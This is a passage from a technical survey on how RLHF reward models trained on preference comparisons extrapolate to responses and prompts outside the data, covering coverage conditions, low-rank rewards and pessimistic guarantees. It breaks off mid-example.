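With finite data, we need an approximate version of the condition. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) uses one from Russo and Van Roy (2013). A new point is ε-independent of the data if some two functions in the class differ by at most ε on the data (measured by the square root of the summed squared differences) but by more than ε at the new point. Otherwise it is ε-dependent. *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (2021) points out that setting ε to 0 gives ordinary linear dependence. For linear rewards with weights of any size, a new difference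 z is ε-dependent if its coverage coefficient √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) is at most √n. In the four-response example, the coefficient of a₄ is far below √n, and that of a₂ is exactly √n.

### A best response outside the data

Song and colleagues use extrapolation to explain why the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often fall together during DPO training. When both fall, the probability of responses outside the data must rise. Their example has one prompt, three responses, and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of ⅓. People compare only y₁ and y₂.

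In both the preprint and the conference version by Song and colleagues, the true weights are (10, 1). But these weights would make y₁ the best response and raise its probability, contrary to the conclusion that the probabilities of both compared responses fall. The two numbers are presumably in the wrong order. With weights (1, 10), the example works as intended:

| Response | Features | True reward | Reference policy | Optimized policy, β = 10 | Optimized policy, β = 1 |
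|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 33.3% | 19.9% | 0.01% |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 33.3% | 31.2% | 1.1% |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | 10 | 33.3% | 48.9% | 98.9% |

The feature difference between y₂ and y₁ is z = (−½, ½). People prefer y₂ to y₁ 98.9% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 4.5. The feature difference between y₃ and y₂ is also z, so y₃ must be better than y₂ by another 4.5. The closed form for the optimal policy under the KL penalty then gives the last two columns.

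The probabilities of both compared responses fall for every value of β. The probability of y₁ falls because it has the lowest reward. The probability of y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(a) + exp(−a)) with a = 4.5/β, which is always below ⅓ because exp(a) + exp(−a) is more than 2. DPO can reach the same policy. In the example, each policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a constant, so the implicit reward is linear in them too.

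The comparisons don't determine the weights themselves, because each response's features sum to 1 and adding t to both weights therefore adds t to all three rewards. The feature-difference covariance Σ has a zero eigenvalue in the direction (1, 1), but the scores still extrapolate correctly because no choice among the three responses depends on that direction. Any constant t cancels here when we normalize the probabilities, although Song and colleagues say that t must be small for the example to work.

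### Why the covariance of raw features is not enough

Song and colleagues check coverage with the average of φφᵀ over the responses in the data, rather than the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common, this matrix has 5/8 and 1/8 on its diagonal and 1/8 off it. Its determinant is 1/16, so it is invertible, and every policy has a finite coverage coefficient by this measure.

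An invertible matrix of this kind would be enough if people gave numerical scores. Scores of 1 for y₁ and 5.5 for y₂ would determine both weights. But it isn't enough for comparisons. Change the features of y₃ from (0, 1) to (0, 2), which leaves the data and the matrix as they were, and consider two weight vectors:

| Response | Features | Reward with weights (1, 10) | Reward with weights (−19, −10) |
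|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | −19 |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | −14.5 |
| Original y₃ | (0, 1) | 10 | −10 |
| Changed y₃ | (0, 2) | 20 | −20 |

Both weight vectors score y₂ 4.5 higher than y₁, so they fit any set of comparisons between those two responses equally well. Both also score the original y₃ 4.5 higher than y₂. But the changed y₃ scores 14.5 higher than y₂ with the first weight vector, which makes it the best of the three responses, and 5.5 lower with the second, which makes it the worst. No number of comparisons between y₁ and y₂ can determine which ranking is correct.

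The feature difference between the changed y₃ and y₂ is (−½, 1½) = (−1, 1) + (½, ½). The first part, (−1, 1), is twice the compared difference z, so it contributes 9 to the reward difference with either set of weights. The second part, (½, ½), is at right angles to z and contributes half the sum of the weights, which is 5.5 in one case and −14.5 in the other.

Training still produces a ranking of y₂ and the changed y₃, but the comparisons don't determine it, so it depends on the starting point and the update rule. If the weights start at zero, every gradient step is a multiple of z, so with unlimited data the weights converge to (−4.5, 4.5) and the changed y₃ scores 9 higher than y₂. That order is right if the true weights are (1, 10) but wrong if they are (−19, −10).

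We can avoid the problem by stating coverage for feature differences, as *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) does. Requiring Σ to be invertible is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the original example would not satisfy it.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent test that starts from raw features. Each row of a matrix holds the features of one compared item, and an added column of ones accounts for the unknown constant in the rewards. With p features and p + 1 items, the exact preference probabilities for all pairs determine the weights if the matrix has rank p + 1. Two features therefore require three items, so y₁ and y₂ are not enough. Adding the changed y₃ would satisfy the test, but adding the original y₃ would not, because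 the three feature vectors would lie on a line. The remaining ambiguity is harmless in that case. According to the paper, real datasets need many more than p + 1 items, since we rarely know whether the reward is linear or which items to compare.

### Simulations with and without shared features

Song and colleagues also simulated a larger problem with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 99 feature vectors at random, scaled so that the absolute values of the entries sum to 1, and added a final response with features (1, 0, …, 0). The true weight of the first feature was 5, and they drew the other weights uniformly between −2 and 2. The final response therefore has a reward of 5, the highest possible for a vector scaled this way. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses only, and checked that the features of these 50 span all 16 dimensions. They again checked the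 raw features rather than their differences, but with 50 random vectors the differences almost certainly span the space as well.

With both DPO and RLHF, the probability of the best response rose although it appeared in no comparison, while the average log-probability of a sample of preferred responses fell. A rough calculation suggests that this was an easy case. If the random vectors were Gaussian before scaling, the best response lies about 13 standard deviations from the average along the first feature, which gives it a coverage coefficient of around 10. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of its estimated reward is then about 0.2, while its lead over the next-best response is typically between 3 and 4. Song and colleagues did not track the other 49 unseen responses, so the experiment does not show how the probabilities of the mediocre ones changed.

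The second simulation had 500 responses with no shared features. Song and colleagues drew each reward independently between −10 and 10, and took all 10,000 comparisons from the first 250 responses, leaving the other 250 unseen. The average probability of an unseen response started at 0.002, its value under a uniform policy, and rose over 5,000 steps of DPO. The plot's scale ends at 0.004, the value at which the unseen responses would hold all the probability.

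The DPO loss is the same however probability is divided between the seen and unseen halves, so the comparisons did not cause this shift. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score and a probability proportional to exp(score). Plain gradient descent then does not change the unseen scores, and in each comparison it raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's. Starting from a uniform policy, this increases the sum of the exponentials, so the unseen half would lose probability. The unseen half gained probability in the experiment, presumably because of a different parametrization or optimizer.

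When the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fall, the policy may therefore have found better responses outside the data, or it may merely have moved probability to responses the data contain no information about.

### New directions and greater distances

A response unlike the data violates the identification condition if it differs from the compared responses in a new direction, but not if it only lies further along a direction that the data cover. Greater distance magnifies the statistical error, which more data can reduce.

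Suppose people compare y₁ and y₂ 10,000 times. The true reward difference is 4.5, and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.10. The original y₃ is twice as far from y₁ as y₂ is, so both numbers double, to 9 and 0.19. A response with features (−9, 10) would be 20 times as far, with a true difference of 90 and a standard error of 1.9. The relative error is about 2% in all three cases, so the estimated order of responses along this line is as reliable far from the data as close to it. But the absolute error matters when training balances this reward against another term, such as a KL penalty.

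Moving t times as far along a covered direction multiplies the coverage coefficient and the error bound by t, and the squared error by t². Keeping the same absolute accuracy at ten times the distance therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

Many responses combine both kinds of novelty. Split the feature difference z of a new response into a part a inside the span of the compared differences and a part b at right angles to it. If the true and estimated weight vectors both have length at most B, the error in the reward difference is at most

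f · √(aᵀΣ⁺a) + 2B · |b|

where f is the bound on the error over the compared pairs, and Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ restricted to the directions that the data cover. The first term shrinks as 1/√n, while the second does not depend on n at all. A short step in a new direction can therefore be harmless, and a long one can be ruinous however large the dataset.

Linearity is a strong assumption, and much weaker ones constrain the reward less away from the data. Suppose we know only that the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance. Two such functions that agree at the nearest data point can differ by up to 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. In the simplest case that Christiansen and colleagues analyze, the worst-case squared error can therefore exceed the best achievable value by up to 4K²δ². This excess grows with the square of the distance, as the error of a linear fit does, but unlike that error,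 it remains even with unlimited data. The bound depends only on distance from the data, so no direction outside the support is covered as it could be under linearity.

Neural networks can also need data in opposite directions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that a two-layer network of unlimited width, trained by gradient descent on a linear function, learns that function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Opposite directions count separately because a ReLU network can have one slope for positive values of a feature and another for negative values, so fitting the positive side does not determine the negative side. With d features, the smallest dataset in their theory consists of d perpendicular vectors and their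 negatives, whereas a linear model would need only the d vectors.

Their experiments agreed with this. Extrapolation error was small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when one feature was constant or when the data contained only one sign of some features. A reward model trained only on answers more polite than some neutral point might therefore extrapolate well to even politer answers and badly to rude ones, even if the true reward is linear in politeness. These results concern networks fitted to observed values, not to comparisons. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that they don't automatically carry over to the smooth units that are now common. The output of a single GELU unit, for example, flattens out on one side, but the output of a network of GELU units grew without limit on both sides.

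### Fisher information in place of probability ratios

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, capture both direction and distance in one number. Their setting has a source distribution S, which supplies the training data, and a target distribution T with different inputs but the same relation between inputs and outcomes. The key quantity is the Fisher information, which is the average curvature of the log loss at the true weights. For linear rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons, it is

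I = average of p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

where p is the probability that the first response wins. Li and colleagues weight comparisons in the same way.

Write I_S and I_T for the Fisher information under the two distributions. The excess risk is the amount by which the average log loss on T exceeds the loss of the true weights. Ge and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, the excess risk of maximum likelihood is with high probability at most a constant times

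Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and δ is the permitted probability of failure. To see where the trace comes from, note that a small error e in the weights raises the loss on T by about ½eᵀI_T e. Since e has a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n, the average increase is ½Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. If the source and target are the same, the trace equals d.

The bound contains no ratio of probabilities. In one example, the source inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, and the target is the same sphere moved a distance r at right angles to the true weights. The two spheres share at most a set of probability zero, so the target gives almost all its probability to inputs that the source never produces. The trace is still only of order d + r². With 100 features, moving the sphere by its own radius of 10 roughly doubles the bound.

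Ge and colleagues also prove that no method, including one that gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target, can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor (apart from the logarithm). But the guarantee applies only above a minimum sample size, which for the two spheres is of order d⁴(1 + r⁶). With 4,096 features and no shift, d⁴ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, far more comparisons than anyone could collect. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be higher than necessary.

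The trace also understates the risk for policy optimization. In the three-response example, with a single unknown reward weight along z, the data compare y₁ with y₂, and the target compares y₁ with the original y₃. The shift doubles the error in the reward difference, but the trace is only 0.045, compared with 1 without the shift, because people prefer y₃ to y₁ almost every time and even a sizable error in the reward barely affects the predicted preference. But a policy optimizer uses the reward itself. To measure the mean squared error of reward differences, we replace I_T with the plain average of z zᵀ under the target, and the result is 4 times as large as without the shift. The theorem also takes T as fixed, whereas an optimized policy depends on the errors of the estimate, which is why Zhu and colleagues needed pessimism.

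The lower bound requires I_S to be invertible, which excludes cases like the changed y₃, where the data do not constrain a relevant direction. The upper and lower bounds both require realizability. Ge and colleagues show that without it, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong weights for the target even with unlimited data. Weighting each training example by the ratio of its probability under T to its probability under S can correct this, but their guarantee for the weighted method requires this ratio to be bounded.

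## New prompts and low-rank rewards

A deployed reward model mostly scores responses to prompts that have no comparison data. Whether existing comparisons help on these new prompts depends on how the reward changes from prompt to prompt, which comparisons only partly determine.

### What comparisons within a prompt leave open

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that these comparisons leave one free constant in the reward for each prompt. They also can't determine the weight of any feature that depends only on the prompt, however many prompts we add.

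These unknowns don't affect the ranking of responses to a single prompt or a policy trained with a KL penalty. They matter when scores are compared across prompts, for instance when a developer discards all training examples that score below 2. Suppose the two answers to a hard question have true rewards of 1 and 2, and the two answers to an easy one have 3 and 4. A reward model that returns 6 and 7 for the first pair and −1 and 0 for the second fits within-prompt comparisons as well as the true rewards do, but the filter would keep both answers to the hard question and discard both answers to the easy one, which have higher true rewards.

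Comparisons across prompts would remove the ambiguity. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. Let W be the covariance of the features among responses to one prompt, and G the covariance across prompts of each prompt's average features. Random pairs from one prompt give Σ = 2W, and random pairs from different prompts give Σ = 2W + 2G, so coverage can only improve. In their experiments, cross-prompt comparisons did better than same-prompt ones, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar and W was therefore small.

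This requires a stronger assumption about people, who must judge an answer to one question against an answer to another on a single scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adds that the reward may change so abruptly between prompts that what we learn on one doesn't transfer to another.

### When old prompts cover a new one

For a linear reward, the identification condition also applies to new prompts. Old comparisons determine the ranking of all responses to a new prompt if every feature difference between those responses lies in the span of the feature differences between responses that people compared on old prompts. Coverage therefore depends on how the responses differ, however unusual or routine the prompt looks. For example, a question about an obscure subject is covered if its answers differ only in familiar ways.

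The second case arises easily when a feature is good for some prompts and bad for others. Let ℓ be the length of a response, and let t range from 0 for a prompt that calls for a tutorial to 1 for a prompt that calls for a quick fact. The features are (ℓ, tℓ) and the true weights are (1, −2).

| Prompt | t | Features | Reward per extra unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 0 | (ℓ, 0) | +1 |
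| Short how-to | ½ | (ℓ, ½ℓ) | 0 |
| Quick fact | 1 | (ℓ, ℓ) | −1 |

If all comparisons come from tutorials, the second entry of every feature difference is zero, so the comparisons don't determine the second weight. A fit that starts this weight at zero leaves it at zero, and for quick factual questions the reward model then prefers longer answers when shorter ones are better. Adding comparisons at any other value of t determines both weights and therefore the reward for every t, but a value close to the first helps little. If we measure the effect of length equally precisely at t = 0 and t = 0.1, the extrapolated effect at t = 1 has a standard error 13 times that of either measurement.

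Without tℓ, the feature map would contain only length. Length varies a lot in the data, so coverage would look excellent even though the reward is wrong.

People do have preferences of this kind, and these vary from person to person. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) asked 12 participants how a robot's distance from a stove should matter when the stove was on and when it was off. Seven described the same general preference, and the other five each had their own variation. One participant, for example, wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off.

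### Low-rank rewards

In the length example, we knew t. A low-rank reward replaces such known descriptions with learned ones:

r(x, y) = u(x)·v(y)

where u(x) and v(y) are vectors of k numbers. If we write the rewards as a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each response, the matrix has rank at most k. The length example has rank one, with u = 1 − 2t and v = ℓ.

A low-rank reward has far fewer parameters. If the prompt and response each have 4,096 features, a reward with a separate weight for every prompt-response pair of features has 16.8 million weights. If the weight matrix has rank 10, about 82,000 numbers are enough to describe it.

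The matrix is partly an idealization, because few texts, apart from generic replies such as refusals, are sensible responses to more than one prompt. In practice, v has to be a function that places similar responses to different prompts close together.

There is some evidence that language models have this kind of structure. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty built matrices of logits, the numbers from which a model computes the probabilities of the next token, with prompts on one side and responses on the other. For a wide range of models, the matrices had low approximate rank. The researchers could also generate a response to one prompt from a linear combination of the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model as having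 logit rank d if no such matrix has a rank above d.

These results are about logits and may not extend to rewards. DPO's implicit reward uses log-probabilities, which equal the logits minus a normalizing term for each token, and that term needn't have low rank. The results also don't show whether human preferences have low rank.

### Three known blocks and one unknown

Split the prompts and the responses into old and new ones, which divides the matrix into four blocks. Suppose we have data on three of them, but none on new responses to new prompts. With one prompt and one response in each group, and rank one, the matrix could be:

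| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | a = 2 | b = 6 |
| New prompt | c = 3 | ? |

Since a = u₁v₁, b = u₁v₂ and c = u₂v₁, the missing entry is

u₂v₂ = (u₁v₂)(u₂v₁)/(u₁v₁) = bc/a = 9

The data don't determine u and v, because we could double every u and halve every v without changing their product. For larger blocks, the missing rewards are R₂₂ = R₂₁R₁₁⁺R₁₂, where R₁₁ is the block for old prompts and old responses and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. This formula is correct if R₁₁ has the same rank as the whole matrix.

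If we already knew that u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1.5, we could compute 1.5 × 6 = 9 from b alone. We need the other two blocks to learn the features.

Dividing by a can turn a small error in a into a large error in the inferred entry when a is close to zero. The next table shows two matrices whose missing entry is 9, and the value we would infer for that entry if we measured a with an error of 0.05 and the other entries exactly.

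| a | b | c | Answer if a is 0.05 too low | Answer if a is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 18 | 6 |

In the second row, measuring a as −0.05 would give −18. If a is exactly zero, b or c must be zero too, and any value of the missing entry fits the data.

### The same problem with comparisons

Comparisons make the two-by-two case unsolvable. The new prompt has only one response with data, so there is nothing to compare it with. We need a third response:

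| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| New prompt | 10 | 12 | ? |

People compare all three responses on the old prompt, but only y₁ and y₂ on the new one. From these comparisons we learn only the differences between rewards. On the old prompt, y₂ beats y₁ by 1 and y₃ beats y₁ by 3. On the new prompt, y₂ beats y₁ by 2. These differences also form a rank-one matrix, so y₃ must beat y₁ by 2 × 3/1 = 6 on the new prompt. Adding 100 to every reward on the new prompt would not change these differences, so the unknown constant for each prompt doesn't affect the result. For rank k, the same method needs at least k old prompts and k + 1 old responses.

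But the divisor is now a difference between two rewards, which can be tiny even when both rewards are large. Measuring a true difference of 1 to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 500 comparisons of y₁ with y₂ on the old prompt, while a true difference of 0.1 takes about 40,000. In the second case, 1,000 comparisons would leave a standard error of 0.063 and a 6% chance of getting the sign wrong, which would also reverse the predicted order of y₁ and y₃ on the new prompt. Two old responses that people like about equally are therefore a poor basis for extrapolation, even if both are good.

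### Guarantees for unseen combinations

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, turned the block argument into a theorem for noisy data and learned functions u and v. Their data are observed scores, fitted by least squares, and not comparisons. They make two assumptions about coverage:

- The training distribution gives enough probability to each of the three known blocks, measured by a ratio of probabilities.
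- In every direction, the average squared size of u over the new prompts is at most a constant times its average over the old prompts. The same holds for v and the responses.

The second assumption bounds the relative condition number separately for prompts and for responses, so feature-space coverage of each replaces response-space coverage of the fourth block.

A small example shows that the second assumption is necessary. Let u be (1, 0) for old prompts and (1, 3) for new ones, and let v take the same values for old and new responses. The reward is then 1 in the three known blocks and 1 + 3·3 = 10 in the fourth. A model that always predicts 1 fits the training data perfectly but is wrong by 9 on every pair of a new prompt and a new response.

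For a reward of rank exactly k, the mean squared error on the test distribution is with high probability at most a constant times

k⁴s + α · k⁶s²/σ²

Here s is the statistical error of the fit, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed scores. The number σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the shared block, after scaling entries by the square roots of their probabilities. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix varies along one of its principal directions. The factor α is at least 1 and grows if the fitted model has a much smaller singular value than the true model.

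The two-by-two case explains both terms. If b and c are off by small amounts δb and δc, then bc/a is off by

(b/a)·δc + (c/a)·δb + δb·δc/a

The ratios b/a and c/a are v₂/v₁ and u₂/u₁, which the second assumption limits. The last part still has a in the denominator, and its square corresponds to s²/σ², so the guarantee requires s to be small compared with σ². The powers of k make the requirement on s stricter. At rank 10, the first term alone is 10,000 times s, so even with a constant of 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would require s to be at most one in a million.

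Too high a rank can also make the prediction wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 everywhere and we fit a rank-two model. The model can set u to (1, 0) for old prompts and (1, 1) for new ones, and set v the same way for old and new responses. This fits the three known blocks exactly but predicts 2 in the fourth, because the second coordinate contributes only when both the prompt and the response are new.

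Simchowitz and colleagues avoid this with a two-stage method. They first fit a model of deliberately high rank, measure how much each direction contributes in the shared block, and drop the directions whose contribution is below a cutoff. They then train a smaller model on fresh data and on the reduced model's predictions for the shared block.

The two-stage method also helps when the singular values fall gradually instead of dropping to zero, as they usually do in real data. If the i-th singular value falls like 1/i^(1+γ), the guarantee for the simple fit improves with rank only for γ above 3, whereas the two-stage method works for any positive γ.

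### Turning a distant input into a new combination

We can sometimes rewrite an input far from the data as a new combination of familiar parts, even if it doesn't look like one. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes an input x as a training example x′, called the anchor, plus the difference x − x′. The prediction is the inner product of a learned vector for the difference and a learned vector for the anchor. For a distant input x, the method picks an anchor x′ such that x − x′ resembles a difference between two training examples.

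Take the function x², with training inputs between 0 and 10. If we write each input as an anchor x′ plus a difference D, the function becomes (x′ + D)² = x′² + 2x′D + D², which has rank three. To predict the value at 15, we can use the anchor 8 and the difference 7. Suppose the old anchors lie between 0 and 3 and the new ones between 7 and 8, while the old differences lie between 0 and 2 and the new ones between 6 and 7. Only new anchors combined with new differences give inputs outside the training range, between 13 and 15. No anchor or difference exceeds 10, so the method can't go beyond 20.

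The guarantee assumes that the three blocks are covered up to a constant κ, that the true function has this bilinear form with k dimensions and absolute values of at most M, and that the average outer products of the true vectors over the shared block have no eigenvalue below σ². (This σ² plays the role that σ plays in the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues.) If the training error is at most σ²/(4κ), then

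test error ≤ training error · κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

With M = 1 and κ = 1, the worst-case bound allows the test error to be up to 6,401 times the training error at σ² = 0.1, and up to 640,001 times at σ² = 0.01. Because σ² can't exceed M/√k, this factor is at least 641 for M = 1 in ten dimensions. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound.

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in robotics, observes that the original method largely assumed the low-rank structure, which confined it to tasks with simple coordinates. The new version uses features from a pretrained vision model and learns which anchors to choose. On five simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded on 79% of trials with unfamiliar goals, 2.6 times the rate of a standard policy. The paper's theory suggests checking, before deployment, whether the differences that an unfamiliar goal requires resemble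 those in the training data.

The same check would make sense for a reward model, but prompts have no natural coordinates that we can subtract, as the positions of target objects do. The success in robotics is therefore only weak evidence that the method would work for text.

### Covering the feature space by adding prompts

When part of a response's feature vector lies outside the directions covered by the comparison data, more comparisons of the same kind don't reduce the resulting error, but new prompts can, by adding directions to the data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea.

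The setting is a linear reward and a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)), trained with a KL penalty on n prompts. Let V be the covariance of the features among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the n prompts. The gradient of the training objective is V(θ* − θ). Training therefore stops when the remaining error in the weights, θ* − θ, lies entirely in directions along which responses to the training prompts never differ.

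If the prompts eventually cover every direction, training recovers θ* exactly once n is large enough. For feature vectors of length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance can't exceed 1/d, so with d = 4,096 the formula gives a sufficient n of more than 10¹⁴ prompts.

The main result needs only the weaker assumption that, for any prompt and response, the part of the feature vector outside the directions covered by V has length at most a constant times 1/n. The trained policy then falls short of the best one by at most about n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms. The bound contains the square root of the uncovered length, so if that length shrank only like n^(−1/2), the guarantee would weaken to n^(−1/4).

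The assumption has to hold for every prompt, including rare ones. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a type whose responses vary in their own direction, a sample of 1,000 prompts misses that type 37% of the time. The uncovered component keeps its full length until the sample includes a prompt of that type.

Li and colleagues describe their rate as independent of the dimension, but the constant in their bound contains the inverse of a product of two smallest positive eigenvalues of V. When only one training prompt supplies some direction, such an eigenvalue is at most of order 1/n, since V averages over n prompts. The constant can then grow like n², which makes the bound useless. The n^(−1/2) rate therefore requires a fixed proportion of the training prompts to supply each direction.

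The theory also assumes that the true reward of every response to a training prompt is known. There are no comparisons, no label noise and no reward model, so the theory describes how well a policy transfers to new prompts when the scores are right. It therefore fits learning from preferences less well than it fits tasks in which a program checks the answers. The rate also assumes enough optimization, which for stochastic gradient ascent means about n⁴ steps for n prompts, or 10¹⁶ steps for 10,000 prompts.

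Li and colleagues ran two sets of simulations on synthetic vectors. The first trained no policy and measured how often a random sample of prompts included all 20 directions, one of which was rare. The second trained policies, with two responses per prompt and features confined to 24 of 32 dimensions or 32 of 38. The shortfall on 15,000 test prompts fell roughly in line with n^(−1/2) as the number of prompts, n, rose from 7 to 22. Over that range n^(−1/2) falls by only 44%, so the experiment can hardly distinguish this rate from others. Each prompt's two responses supply only one direction, so 22 prompts left at least two of the 24 directions, or ten of the 32, uncovered.

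### Placing a new person with a few comparisons

The rows of the matrix can also represent people. Each person's reward is then a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions, so a newcomer's comparisons only have to determine the weights. The blocks are the same as before, with earlier annotators as the old rows and the newcomer's few comparisons as the third block.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn the shared functions from many annotators, then fit a new person's weights by logistic regression. They bound the gap between training error and error on the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound doesn't go to zero even with unlimited comparisons from each, because new people may differ from all of them. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes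 from a new annotator.

Most of the tests used simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 text properties, such as length. After ten comparisons, the method predicted the choices of 500 new simulated people about 70% of the time.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly the same model on real people. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by participants from 75 countries, it fitted the shared functions using data from 643 people and fitted weights for 643 others using about four comparisons each. Accuracy for the new people was 71%, against 61% for a single reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons per new person, the advantage was smaller (66–67% against 60–64%). Four comparisons have only 16 possible outcomes, so they can estimate a person's weights only roughly.

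The shared functions must also preserve the directions in which people disagree. When Barreto and colleagues instead took the features of a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons and refitted only the last layer for each new person, the adapted model did no better than the original. They concluded that features learned without distinguishing between annotators fail to capture how the population varies.

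## Reward classes richer than linear

A neural reward model learns its features along with its weights, so its possible rewards do not form a linear class, and the matrix Σ no longer describes everything the comparisons determine. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) define a coverage coefficient for any class of rewards. This coefficient can be small for classes far richer than the linear one, but very large for a class with only 21 parameters.

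### A coverage coefficient for any class

Let h = r* − r be the error of a candidate reward r, where r* is the true reward. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

(average of h under π − average of h under ν) / √(average of (h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂))² over the compared pairs)

with 0/0 counted as 0, and a negative maximum also counted as 0. Here ν is a fixed distribution of responses that does the job of the reference vector v: subtracting its average cancels the constant that comparisons leave open. The numerator is the amount by which r undervalues the target policy π relative to ν. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of r on the data.

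The guarantee has the same form as in the linear case. The algorithm is the pessimistic one described earlier, which judges each policy by its worst-case advantage over ν. With high probability, every reward it keeps as plausible has an error of at most about κ√(log N/n) on the compared pairs, where N is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. By the definition of the coefficient, these rewards undervalue π by at most the coefficient times that error, and the learned policy falls short of π by no more than this. For linear rewards, log N is d up to a logarithmic factor, which recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

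If π is ν, the numerator is zero and so is the coefficient. The learned policy is therefore at least as good as ν with the same high probability, however sparse the data. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend setting ν to the distribution of the compared responses.

For a linear class, h is e·φ, where e is the error in the weights. The fraction then becomes e·m/√(eᵀΣe), where m is the difference between the average feature vectors of π and ν. Its largest value is √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m), as in the linear guarantee. The length of e cancels, so even a tiny error in the worst direction gives this maximum.

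At the other extreme, allow every function. Suppose both compared responses come independently from μ, take ν = μ, and write ρ for the ratio π/μ. The numerator is then the average of (ρ − 1)·h under μ, and the denominator is the square root of twice the variance of h. Cauchy–Schwarz gives a maximum of

√((average of ρ under π − 1)/2)

which h = ρ − 1 attains. This is a quantity made only of probability ratios, and it is less than √C, where C is the largest ratio. Zhan and colleagues state the bound as C, which is true but loose. Their own lower bound supports the square root: on some problem, every method loses at least on the order of √(C/n). The problem has a response A that makes up a fraction 1/C of the data. With C = 100 and 10,000 comparisons, only about 200 of them compare A with something else, so the standard error of its relative reward is about 0.14.

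Between these extremes, the coefficient depends on the data, the policy and the class together. Suppose that a single number s describes each response, and that s is −1, 0 or 1 equally often in the data. Consider two target policies, one that always returns a response with s = 1 and one that always returns s = 2:

| Rewards allowed | Coefficient, always s = 1 | Coefficient, always s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
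| Linear in s | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| Quadratic in s | 1 | 5.3 |
| Cubic in s | 1 | infinite |
| All functions | 1 | infinite |

The choice of reward class hardly matters for the policy that stays inside the data. For the policy that leaves it, allowing a quadratic term multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 9. Allowing a cubic term makes the problem unsolvable, because s³ − s is zero at all three data points (s = −1, 0 and 1) but 6 at s = 2, so comparisons at those points cannot determine its coefficient.

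In text, data can cover every part of a response without covering the whole response. In an example adapted from Zhan and colleagues, every response has two sentences, each either blunt or tactful, and every compared response contains one of each, in either order. All the compared responses have a reward of 1 whether people value bluntness at 1 per sentence and tact at 0, or the reverse. In both cases, the two responses in each comparison are equally likely to be preferred, so the data can't determine whether a response with two blunt sentences is worth 2 or 0. Yet a policy that always writes two blunt sentences has a probability ratio of only 2 for each sentence taken separately.

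To make pessimism practical, *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) reduces a version of it to minimizing one loss, the usual comparison loss plus a term that raises the probability of preferred responses. Its guarantee also uses a coefficient that depends on the data, policy and reward class, but the bound grows with the square of that coefficient. If the coefficient rises tenfold, this bound requires 10,000 times as many comparisons, while the bound of Zhan and colleagues requires 100 times as many.

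### A neuron that hides from the data

These guarantees depend on the size of the class only through log N. When there are few parameters, log N is small, but the coefficient can still be huge.

A ReLU neuron computes max(0, w·φ + b). With 20 features it has 21 parameters, one more than a linear reward. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and let u be one of them. Consider the reward

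r(φ) = max(0, 10·(u·φ − 0.9))

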